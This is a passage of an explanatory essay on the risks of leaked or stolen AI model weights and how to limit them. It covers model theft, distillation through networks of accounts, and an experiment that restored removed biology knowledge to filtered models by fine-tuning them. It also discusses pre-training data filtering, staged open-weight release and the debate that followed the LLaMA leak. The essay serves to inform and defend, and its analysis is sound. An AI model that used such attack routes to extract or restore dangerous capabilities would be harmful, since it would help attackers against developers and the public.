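| What takedowns can do | slow the spread | nothing |

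A model stolen in secret would have only one user, but that user might run thousands of copies and direct them at military or industrial targets. The thief could also study the model to improve its own models, so the effects could last after the stolen model was no longer ahead. The harm might appear as a successful spying campaign that nobody connects to the theft. The LLaMA leak is almost no guide here, since everything known about the model's misuse involves people who could get it openly.

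*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND Corporation, 2024) sorts attackers into five levels: amateurs, professional hackers looking for easy targets, criminal syndicates and insiders, the routine operations of leading states, and those states' top-priority operations. The miqu leak took only one careless or enthusiastic insider. Measures that stop an amateur would do little against the most capable states, and RAND concluded that protecting weights from those states would require much more investment over several years.

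*International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) says that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced stronger security and other safeguards in 2025, after they could not rule out that their new models could help someone make a biological weapon. Outsiders cannot tell from such announcements whether the measures would stop a determined state from stealing the weights.

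A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without taking the weights. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on another model's answers, as Stanford did on a small scale with Alpaca. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of using large networks of accounts to do this with Claude. Martindale (2026) reports in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that direct attempts may be fairly easy to stop, but that it is much harder to stop a company from buying other people's conversations with a model. If distillation helps open-weight models catch up, it also shortens the replacement time after a leak.

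### Limiting the harm after a leak

Takedowns would probably do little more than slow casual users. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of people on 4chan who make fake nude images, found that 63% of the models on one sharing platform had disappeared at least once from the site that first hosted them but could still be downloaded through other links. The researchers advise sites to focus on stopping harmful models before they are published.

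In the Firefox experiment, the model had time to build an attack because the fix was public before users received it. Software companies could reduce the damage from such attacks by delivering updates faster, whether the attacker had a leaked model or one obtained lawfully.

A developer can also prepare for a leak before training begins, by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this with knowledge related to biological weapons. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, and filtered the data for some of them in two stages:

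1. A program searched every document for words on a list of suspicious terms. It kept documents with fewer than two of these terms, which made up about 92% of the main dataset.
2. A small language model, trained on documents that experts and other models had labelled, read the rest and decided which to remove.

The two-stage filter used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. The strictest version skipped the second stage and discarded every document the word search flagged, about 8% of the main dataset.

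The filtered models did much worse on a multiple-choice test of weapons-related biology but about as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated tests. O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on the missing subject, which an attacker has to teach almost from the beginning. The models resisted the attack for up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models that the researchers had safeguarded after training.

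A filtered model can still use the missing information if an attacker supplies it, for example through a search tool. A second safeguard, which scrambles the model's internal processing of dangerous topics, helped with this, but none of the defences withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied documents. The models were also tiny by 2026 standards, and a multiple-choice test is an imperfect measure of whether someone could make a weapon.

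Filtering is also poorly suited to preventing cyberattacks, the danger that has grown most since 2023. A developer can remove papers on dangerous viruses without making a model noticeably worse at most jobs, but Bengio and colleagues point out that the coding skills customers value are also useful for cyberattacks. They add that filtering may work less well against simple behaviour such as writing offensive text, which was much of what people did with LLaMA.

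### The debate over open-weight models

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, published in November 2026, proposes rules for deliberate release. Its authors are Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models. They recommend stricter limits for open-weight models than for closed ones. They also want developers to test a model after trying to remove its safeguards, and then to place it in one of three zones:

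- Green: the developer can publish the weights, because the risk is acceptable even if people alter the model.
- Yellow: the developer should restrict access or release the model in stages.
- Red: the developer should suspend the release.

Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages, first to selected security partners for testing, then to customers as a service, and finally as weights. The framework presents this as a good example, though Z.AI was describing its own product. Two months after that release, Epoch AI used the model to build its Firefox attacks, so staging gave defenders some time but did not remove the model's ability to help build attacks.

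A leak skips all these stages. Developers of closed models could still use the framework's tests to measure what their models can do without safeguards. The results would show how much harm a leak might do and how much to spend on preventing one.

The White House has a voluntary scheme to review certain closed models for hacking risk, but as of August 2026 it reportedly did not cover open-weight models (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*). That month, *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that the US government was considering a ban on open-weight AI. Supporters had published an open letter on the importance of open models, which is discussed in *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). In September China warned of countermeasures if the US tried to constrain Chinese models.

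Both sides have used the break-in at Hugging Face to support their arguments. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, and its chief executive, Delangue, told The Next Web that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic, replied that attackers adapt faster than defenders, since a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week while a hospital needs longer.

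An American ban could stop American companies from publishing weights and make it riskier for American businesses to use Chinese models, but criminals could still download those models from abroad. Lambert estimates that until mid-October 2026, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models were better than the best Western one.

### Is the LLaMA case reassuring?

There is a strong case that the danger of a leak today is overstated. LLaMA spread about as widely as a model can, yet more than three years later its known misuse consists mostly of crude chatbots and research prototypes. Better open-weight models have followed every few months, and the warnings of 2023 could have come true with any of them. The explanation may be that criminals could already produce the text they needed, but still need victims who believe them, ways to collect the money and, for a biological weapon, laboratory skill.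 On this view, a leaked leading model would give people, including defenders, capabilities they would have had within months anyway.

The opposing case is that LLaMA was too weak for its leak to test the most serious fears. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) argued that some future models would be too dangerous to publish, but that existing models arguably did not yet pose the most extreme risks. They would have expected no catastrophe from LLaMA, as would people who thought open models were safe, so the absence of one does not show which side is right.

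Later open-weight releases are better evidence than the LLaMA leak of what a leak today would do, but their developers chose to publish them. Some developers held back their strongest models, and others tested for severe risks first. A thief or leaker would probably take the most capable model available, even if its developer had judged it too dangerous to release.

The case for not worrying about a leak today is stronger for scams and propaganda, because people have had capable models for years and the models of 2023 could already produce much of this material. It is much weaker for cyberattacks and biological weapons, because LLaMA could help little with either.
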